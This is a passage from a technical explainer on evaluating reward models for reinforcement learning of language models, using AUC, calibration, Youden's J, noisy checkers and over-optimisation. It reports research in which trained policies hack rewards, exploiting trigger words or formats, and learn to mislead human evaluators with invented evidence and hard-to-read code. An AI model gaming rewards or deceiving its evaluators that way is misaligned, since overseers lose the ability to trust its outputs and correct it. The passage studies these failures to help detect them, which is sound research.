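| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The 3-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is 15 problems out of 500, with one attempt at each. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points. Testing both policies on the same problems probably reduces this somewhat. The hybrid policy also led on all four other benchmarks, which makes a real advantage more likely, but another training run might have ranked the two policies differently.

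AUC cannot explain that advantage. The hybrid reward never scores an attempt that passes the tests below one that fails them, so its AUC against the test results is 1 apart from ties, whichever reward model it contains. The tests-only reward also has an AUC of 1. The two rewards differ in how they treat attempts with the same test result. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the tests give no signal, but the hybrid reward still scores some attempts higher than others.

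SWE-RM's AUC was 0.783 on attempts by the weaker coding model and 0.768 on attempts by the stronger one. Yet on the four other benchmarks, a policy trained with SWE-RM alone did about as well as one trained with the tests. Part of the reason may be that the tests are imperfect, so the AUC counts some of SWE-RM's correct judgements as errors.

The policy trained with the poorly calibrated reward model scored half to two thirds as high as the one trained with tests alone. A gap that large is unlikely to be sampling error in the benchmarks. A reward model that looks acceptable in best-of-n selection can therefore seriously damage a policy, but low AUC, poor calibration and too little training data are all possible causes of the low scores here.

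Shum and colleagues measured the AUC of more than a dozen variants of the reward model. Several had a higher AUC than the finished SWE-RM on attempts by the weaker coding model. One variant, trained on a single collection, reached 0.814. Training policies against several of these variants, with repeated runs, would be a better and more direct test of whether AUC predicts the gain from training.

### Close AUCs and an 11-point difference in selection

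SWE-RM and an older reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier, had almost the same AUC on attempts by the weaker coding model, but very different results in best-of-32 selection. Without selection, this coding model solved 51.6% of the problems.

| Reward model | Longest input (tokens) | AUC | ECE | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 32,000 | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 76,000 | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
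| SWE-RM | 256,000 | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym verifier selected no better than a random draw, which a pooled AUC of 0.776 does not rule out.

Input length probably explains much of the gap with SWE-RM. Coding attempts are long, and a reward model cannot score one that exceeds its input limit. When Shum and colleagues restricted the input to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of attempts fitted, and best-of-32 selection solved 67.4% of the problems, compared with 74.4% at 256,000 tokens. Choosing attempts at random would have solved about 67%, so a short limit can remove nearly all the benefit of selection.

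The DeepSWE verifier's limit of 76,000 tokens should have covered most attempts, since 88% of those in the length test fit within 64,000. It still gained only 1.6 points, so input length doesn't fully explain the results. The team did not train policies against either of the older reward models, so this comparison covers only selection.

### Asking a teacher whether it wrote the answer

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* gives a cleaner comparison of two rewards, with three training runs for each. The policy is Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. For each of the policy's answers, a much stronger teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, estimates the probability that it wrote the answer itself. The logarithm of that probability is the authorship reward. The experiment also has a correctness reward, for which the same teacher estimates the probability that the answer is correct, and a checker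 reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

The team trained the policy with GRPO on 1,000 questions per task, making two passes through them and generating four answers per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA), school maths (GSM8K), Python programs (KodCode) and database queries (Spider). The first table shows the AUCs, and the second shows accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the three runs.

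| Task | AUC, authorship | AUC, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| GSM8K | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| KodCode | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Spider | 0.88 | 0.87 |

| Task | Before training | Authorship reward | Correctness reward | Checker reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 57.9% | 70.3% | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| GSM8K | 55.7% | 68.8% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| KodCode | 38.8% | 44.3% | 45.7% | 47.0% |
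| Spider | 47.9% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 59.0% |

On the first three tasks, the correctness reward had the higher AUC and trained policies that scored 1.4, 0.1 and 1.4 points higher. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of up to 3.6 points on those tasks. On GSM8K, an AUC advantage of 0.06 brought essentially no extra accuracy.

On Spider, the authorship reward's AUC was only 0.01 higher than the correctness reward's, but the policies it trained were 19 points more accurate on average. The gap is due to one of the three runs with the correctness reward, which scored 0% while the other two reached 61.5% and 60.3%. The policy in that run learned to surround its queries with prose, which the evaluation program rejects. None of its first 400 training outputs had this format, but 391 of the last 400 did, and the teacher rated 270 of those 391 more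 likely correct than not. A test on the starting policy's outputs would have contained no examples of this error.

The two AUCs are also less comparable than they look. Both use answers written during the authorship runs, so neither covers the answers the policy wrote while training on the correctness reward. Both also pool answers to different questions. On CommonsenseQA, the teacher's log-probability of correctness explains 31% of the variance in the authorship reward across all answers, but only 5% among answers to the same question. Much of the correlation between the two rewards on that dataset therefore comes from some questions being easier than others.

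The checker reward agrees perfectly with the labels, so its AUC is 1, but it trained the best policies on only two of the four tasks. One reason is that it often gives every answer in a group the same reward, which provides no training signal. This happened in between 74% and 93% of the groups of four answers, compared with at most 1.1% for the authorship reward. The authorship reward can also reflect partial progress. In pairs of KodCode programs that both failed, the program that passed more of the individual tests received the higher reward 61.8% of the time. AUC doesn't measure this advantage because it leaves out comparisons between two wrong answers.

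The study also weakens the case that a reward needs good calibration. The authorship probability, read as a probability of correctness, had an ECE of 0.44 on CommonsenseQA and 0.37 on GSM8K, mostly because it was far too low. Yet the policies made their two largest gains on those tasks, 12.4 and 13.0 points. They gained 5.4 points on KodCode, where the ECE was 0.09.

### The same AUC with different gains

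Before the main experiment, the team tried four ways of turning the teacher's authorship probability p into a reward. Three were p itself, log p and the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), which all rank any set of answers in the same order and so have the same AUC. The fourth gives a reward of 1 if p is above one half and 0 otherwise.

| Reward | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on KodCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
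| log p | +21.0 | +5.7 | +13.3 |
| log-odds | +15.0 | +3.7 | +9.3 |
| p | +17.7 | +0.3 | +9.0 |
| Verdict | +11.7 | +3.0 | +7.3 |

This is the most direct test of whether the distances between scores matter when their order stays the same. The mean gain was 4.3 points larger with log p than with p, but each mean has a standard error of about 2 points and comes from a single short run. The result fits the theory that these distances affect training, but it is too noisy to show by how much. The verdict did worst, probably because it records only whether p is above or below one half.

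### A pass-or-fail reward is one point on the ROC curve

Once a developer picks a threshold and trains on pass or fail, only the point for that threshold on the ROC curve matters. The mean gap is then the true-positive rate (TPR) minus the false-positive rate (FPR), a difference known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

On the graph, J is the height of that point above the diagonal line for random guessing. The AUC of the continuous score averages over many thresholds that training never uses, so it can be high even when J at the chosen threshold is low or negative.

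The earlier reward model with an AUC of 0.90 scored correct outputs 0.45 and incorrect ones 0.40, except for the 10% of incorrect outputs that it overrated at 1.0. With a threshold of 0.42, every correct output passes and so do 10% of the incorrect ones, so J is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, no correct output passes but 10% of the incorrect ones still do, so J is −0.10 and training rewards only incorrect outputs. A developer who plans to train on verdicts should therefore compute J at the threshold they will use, or equivalently the AUC of the verdicts, which equals ½(1 + J).

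*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes two checkers with very different J values. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model judging the same task rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives 0.50. The team kept the rule-based checker and had a small language model recheck some of its rejections. They used the results to estimate how many correct answers the rules reject and to adjust the gradient. This improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone.

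### Training with artificial errors

In their experiments with artificial errors, Rad and colleagues randomly changed a reliable checker's verdicts to set both error rates exactly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight outputs per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the policy solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

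| TPR | FPR | J | AUC of the verdicts | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 20.8% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 18.6% |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 16.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

A J slightly below zero destroyed the policy, whereas a J of 0.3 improved it only modestly. Rad and colleagues suggest that part of the damage came from overlong outputs. A failing policy may write longer answers, and the training software scores any output over the length limit as a failure, which lowers J further.

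In the two settings with a J of 0.3, the type of error also mattered. Rejecting 70% of the correct programs did less harm than accepting 70% of the incorrect ones. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can explain this. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, that standard deviation is 0.19 when the checker rejects correct programs and 0.44 when it accepts incorrect ones. In very large groups, the push towards correct programs is therefore 2.3 times as strong when the checker rejects correct programs. In groups of eight it is only about 1.25 times as strong, because most groups in that setting contain no rewarded program.

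Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict the opposite order, with errors vanishing faster when the checker accepts every correct output. This prediction applies once nearly all outputs are correct, and a policy that solves a fifth of its problems is far from that point.

How errors are spread over outputs can matter as much as their rate. *Checking the Checkers* summarises experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups reduced performance by less than 2 points. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts reduced it by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was 0.8, compared with 0.7 when 15% of groups were flipped. When the flips affect whole groups, the verdicts in most groups remain entirely correct.

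*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives that training with errors ends at a worse policy. In Rad and colleagues' model, which has no KL penalty, errors only slow training as long as J is positive. A KL penalty can reconcile the two results, because training then settles where the penalty's pull balances the push from the reward. A lower J weakens that push, so the policy settles closer to where it started, and longer training won't close the gap with error-free training.

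Errors in ordinary tests may be less harmful than randomly added ones if the policy does not learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compares training with ordinary, overly lenient tests for Python programs to training with stricter tests. The lenient tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow. J was well above zero throughout. Still, close to half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs. These were concentrated in particular problems, so an average error rate can hide a few very poor sets of tests.

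### Whether there is a minimum score

The table above suggests that training fails once J falls to 0, which is an AUC of 0.5 for the verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Lv and colleagues found the same threshold for Qwen2.5-7B. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, J was only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. When they flipped half, the policy learned nothing. The threshold was higher for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed when 30% were flipped, at a J of 0.4.

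Real judges can fail at much higher values of J. Yan and colleagues found that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges with 92% or more improved it. If a judge makes both types of error at the same rate, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, about three times the value at which Qwen2.5-7B learned well from randomly flipped rewards. A judge's errors follow patterns that a policy can learn, which may explain why a judge needs a higher J. The review presents this accuracy range as only a rough guide.

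*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaces some correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most policies did nearly as well with up to 30% of the answers replaced as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving on maths and science with 70% replaced, but they and Llama did worse on graph problems with 50% replaced.

A policy can learn even when most of the reference answers are wrong. Suppose 70% of the references are replaced with the most common wrong answer to each question, and that answer accounts for 30% of wrong outputs. The checker then accepts 30% of correct outputs and 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of incorrect ones, so J averages +0.09. On the corrupted questions, however, J is negative and training favours the wrong answer. The overall result depends on how much of what the policy learns on one question carries over to others, which average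 J doesn't measure.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports no safe level of such errors. Compared with clean training, accuracy over five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and by 9.8 points with 100%. The title makes the disagreement with the previous study sound larger than it is, since a loss of a point or two can also count as "nearly as well as with clean data". The result at 100% is hard to reconcile with a threshold at J = 0. J is negative when every reference is wrong, so the simple model predicts collapse, but accuracy fell by only about 10 points. Learning a particular wrong answer to one question may do little harm on other questions.

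Rewards with no information have sometimes appeared to work. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but gave Llama and OLMo models little or no benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses conflicting explanations, including memorised test problems and the way the training algorithm limits its updates. Memorisation is plausible because the Qwen model, when shown the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. A developer who tests a reward by training a model and checking its score on a benchmark it may have memorised could conclude that a reward with an AUC of 0.5 is useful.

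The most serious failures can occur with a checker that has an excellent AUC before training. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, also summarised in *Checking the Checkers*, the checker accepted any answer that contained a trigger. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to produce it and finished at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy initially wrote the trigger and how large an advantage the trigger gave. If a trigger appears in 1% of wrong outputs and the checker makes no other errors, J is 0.99 and the AUC of the verdicts is 0.995.

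## How the score changes while the policy trains

An AUC measured before training describes how well the reward model ranks the starting policy's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the AUC can fall even if the reward model stays the same. The earlier reward model with an AUC of 0.90 scores correct outputs 0.45 and most incorrect ones 0.40, but it overrates 10% of the incorrect ones at 1.0. Training makes the overrated outputs more common, and when they make up 60% of the incorrect outputs, the AUC is 0.40.

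*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This flaw hardly affects the AUC if the starting policy rarely apologises, but it matters a lot once training has made apologies common.

### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic description of over-optimisation, the stage at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the training pairs for smaller reward models. The team then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these formulas to the gain in true reward:

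best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. A larger a makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger b makes it start to fall sooner. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and the reinforcement-learning gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples per prompt, which is too many to draw in practice. Training doesn't have this practical limit, because each update can move the policy further.

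Later work supports the general pattern more firmly than the exact formulas. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the true reward as improving at first and then often getting worse. It also cites Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem. But the true reward doesn't always fall within a run, and in some of the summarisation experiments described below, it levelled off under PPO. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), greater reasoning ability does not necessarily make a generative reward model harder to over-optimise.

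### Falling agreement and retraining the reward model

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tracked ranking accuracy as a policy trained on a small artificial task. Each output is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy function of its position, and the reward model is a neural network with one hidden layer of four units. They drew pairs from the current policy and counted how often the reward model and the true reward ranked them the same way. Agreement was high at first but fell quickly as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

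Such a small network can't fit the whole surface, so it fits the region its training data cover. Ackermann and colleagues argue that the same happens with any reward model that can't represent the true reward exactly. The model that best fits the starting policy's outputs is generally not the one that best fits later outputs, even with unlimited data from the starting policy.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old preference pairs, giving each pair the weight

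π_now(better) · π_now(worse) / ( π_start(better) · π_start(worse) )

Pairs count for more when the current policy is more likely to write them, and nobody has to collect new outputs or labels. In the square, retraining after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary PPO levelled off early.

In the language-model experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied the true reward. The table shows how often it scored the policy's answer above a reference answer. Ordinary training means PPO, except for Pythia 6.9B, where it means GRPO.

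| Policy and task | Before training | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained once | Retrained twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 27.5% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 12.5% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
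| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 39.3% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for the three trained policies. The gains on summaries are well above these deviations, while the gains on the chatbot task are small. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results instead, the win rate for Pythia 1B summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with two retrainings. Computation time on eight processors increased modestly, from 549 to 653 minutes.

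It is less clear that the reweighting produced these gains. The probability of a whole answer can change enormously during training, which makes the raw weights unstable. The team therefore flattened them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that has become a million times less likely then keeps about 99% of its weight, so the retrained reward model learns from almost the same data as before.

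The team also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy at each retraining. In single runs on Pythia 1B, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for the full method with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, so they do not isolate the effect of the reweighting. The language-model results cover only policy quality, so the direct evidence that agreement falls comes from the square.

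Retraining on new outputs works only if their labels are good. Ackermann and colleagues tested an earlier method that samples ten answers per prompt from the current policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels an answer from the largest group as better. The method did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four comparisons, including both summarisation comparisons. Fresh human labels are safer, but they don't eliminate over-optimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wolf and colleagues found that repeated retraining with updated feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

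Even a good new reward model can change the policy abruptly. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several outputs tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal policy between them. Adding a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature T, prevents such jumps. If each answer counts as a single action, changing every reward by at most ε then moves the optimal policy by at most ε/(2T) in total variation distance. With ε = 0.01 and T = 0.05, this limit is 0.1. A developer who retrains the reward model should measure the AUC again afterwards, because both the scores and the outputs will have changed.

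### Offline tests that track over-optimisation

Wen, Lou and colleagues concluded from their simulated experiments that accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which test sets reflect it best. They used 14 public reward models to choose among up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 maths problems, then fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the results. With f for the true-reward curve and g for the reward model's own curve, their measure of over-optimisation is

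γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

A γ of 0 means the curves coincide. Measuring γ takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so the team looked for tests that predict γ with less computation. They compared 16 test designs, using correctness as the true reward. The table gives r² for six of the designs and both policies, where r² is the share of the variation in γ that a design's scores explain.

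| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Measure | r², Mistral 7B policy | r², Llama 3 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 before preference training | pair accuracy | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | pair accuracy | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 3 style variants from GPT-4o | 3 style variants from GPT-4o | average over all 9 pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
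| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | average over all 9 pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | correct beats every incorrect | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | correct beats every incorrect | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The first row is RewardBench's design for maths, and it barely predicts γ. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so length alone can distinguish them. Answers from several models predict γ much better than style variants of one answer do.

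If there are no ties, the average over all nine pairs is a within-prompt AUC. It tracks over-optimisation well, but the stricter measure does somewhat better, probably because it fails if even one wrong answer is overrated, which is the kind of error best-of-n is sensitive to.

γ also correlated with the results of PPO, with an r² above 0.7. But the design that best predicts γ isn't necessarily the best guide to training. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ reached only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against designing a benchmark only to predict γ. All these tests use a fixed set of answers, so they can favour a reward model that is likely to hold up but can't detect what happens in a particular run. The group's earlier *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also favoured comparing one correct answer with many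 incorrect ones, but the agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Policies that learn to mislead the people labelling them

The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with fresh human judgements, among other checks, because a high reward-model score is not enough. However, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that human judgements may be less reliable for the trained policy's outputs than for the starting policy's.

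The team used two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the policy reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question and argues for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit determined the correct answer. In APPS, the policy writes a Python program that must pass a set of unit tests, 34 on average. The team trained the policies, versions of Llama-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, with PPO.

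For the questions, one reward model was trained on general Chatbot Arena votes and another on human judgements of answers and arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, to imitate evaluators, who tended to write a few simple tests.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to judge outputs from before and after training. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had produced them. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements.

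| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Human approval rose in all three settings without a matching gain in correctness. In the second setting, the evaluators ended up with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that were hard to read. Some of these programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed most of the full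 set of tests.

Training on the true reward instead improved correctness and misled evaluators far less often, so the main cause seems to be the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The experiment covers only two tasks and small models that are now old. The evaluators also had limited time, and would presumably have caught more of the errors with an hour per program.

An AUC check against fresh human labels can miss such a failure. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, compared with 0.49 for the full tests. A reward that correlates more strongly with human judgements than the ground truth does is likely to share people's mistakes.

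Suppose a reward model gives correct outputs a score of 0.6, persuasive wrong outputs 0.9, and clumsy wrong outputs 0.3. Human labelers accept all the correct and persuasive outputs and reject the clumsy ones. Before training, 10% of the wrong outputs are persuasive, so the true AUC is 0.90. If training raises that share to 50%, the true AUC falls to 0.50. But an AUC based on the human labels is 1 both times, because every output that the labelers accept scores higher than every output they reject.

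Ageing labels can also make a reward model look worse than it is. If the evaluators' extra mistakes are unrelated to the model's scores, the measured AUC falls towards 0.5 even when the model ranks outputs as well as before.

An automatic detector has the same weakness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested a probe that uses a model's internal activations to recognise bad outputs. An earlier version had reached an AUC of 0.993 on programs from a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the outputs of the newly trained policy.

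### Measuring the AUC again at checkpoints

To repeat the measurement during training, a developer saves the policy at intervals and samples several outputs from each checkpoint on the same held-out prompts. They score the outputs with the reward model, collect new labels and compute the within-prompt AUC. To check whether the labelling standard has drifted, they can mix some previously labelled outputs into each batch without telling the labellers. This doesn't reveal new kinds of errors that fool the labellers, so the developer also needs a stronger check on a subset, such as a larger set of unit tests or review by experts with more time.

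The average AUC across prompts can fall just because the policy has improved. Suppose a test has 60 easy prompts with an AUC of 0.9 and 40 hard ones with an AUC of 0.6, for an average of 0.78. If the policy learns to solve 50 of the easy prompts every time, those prompts have no incorrect outputs left and drop out. The average over the remaining 50 is 0.66, although the reward model ranks outputs no worse on any of them. A fair comparison between checkpoints therefore uses only prompts that have both correct and incorrect outputs at every checkpoint. The developer should also report how many prompts dropped out.

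With 200 prompts and 16 outputs each, every checkpoint needs 3,200 labels. If software can check the answers, the main expense is generating them. Human labeling takes much longer. The evaluators in the study of misleading outputs spent about nine minutes on each program, so labeling 3,200 programs would take about 500 hours, more than three times the 150 hours of human work in the whole study. Ten checkpoints would take about 5,000 hours, so a developer relying on people would have to use fewer outputs or measure less often.

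A second reward model can supply cheap labels, though it may share the first one's errors. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the score distributions of the trained reward models and a gold reward model every 300 steps, using 2,000 unseen instructions. It compares whole distributions because averages can hide disagreement on the highest-scored outputs, which affect training most. An AUC is also an average, so a developer should check the top-scored outputs separately.

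Whether the AUC gives enough warning depends on how quickly the harmful outputs spread. The earlier example with rare overrated outputs is a favourable case. In that example, correct outputs score 0, ordinary wrong ones −1 and overrated ones +1. As before, a higher β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Correct | Overrated wrong | AUC on current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.998 |
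| 1 | 73% | 0.4% | 0.985 |
| 2 | 87% | 1.3% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 92% | 4% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 77% | 23% | 0.02 |

Accuracy peaks at a β of about 3.1, but the AUC has already fallen by 0.10 at β = 2. A developer who measured the AUC at β = 2 would have a warning while the policy was still improving. Measuring only at β = 0, 3 and 5 would delay that warning until accuracy had almost peaked.

In this example, accuracy peaks exactly when the AUC reaches 0.5, because the two kinds of wrong output score equally far from the correct ones. With other scores, accuracy would peak at a different AUC. The mean gap between the scores of correct and incorrect outputs reaches zero at the peak whatever the scores are, and the developer can compute it from the same data.

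There is much less experimental evidence on timing. In the two-dimensional task, agreement falls as the policy moves away from its starting point, but this doesn't establish how much warning a developer would get with a language model. In the failed database-query run described earlier, the format that ruined the policy was absent at first and in almost every output by the end. Labelling outputs partway through would probably have caught the change, but only if it was done after the format appeared and before it became widespread. A developer who doesn't know how fast a policy will change can save checkpoints often, label outputs from only some of them, and go back to the ones in between when the AUC drops.
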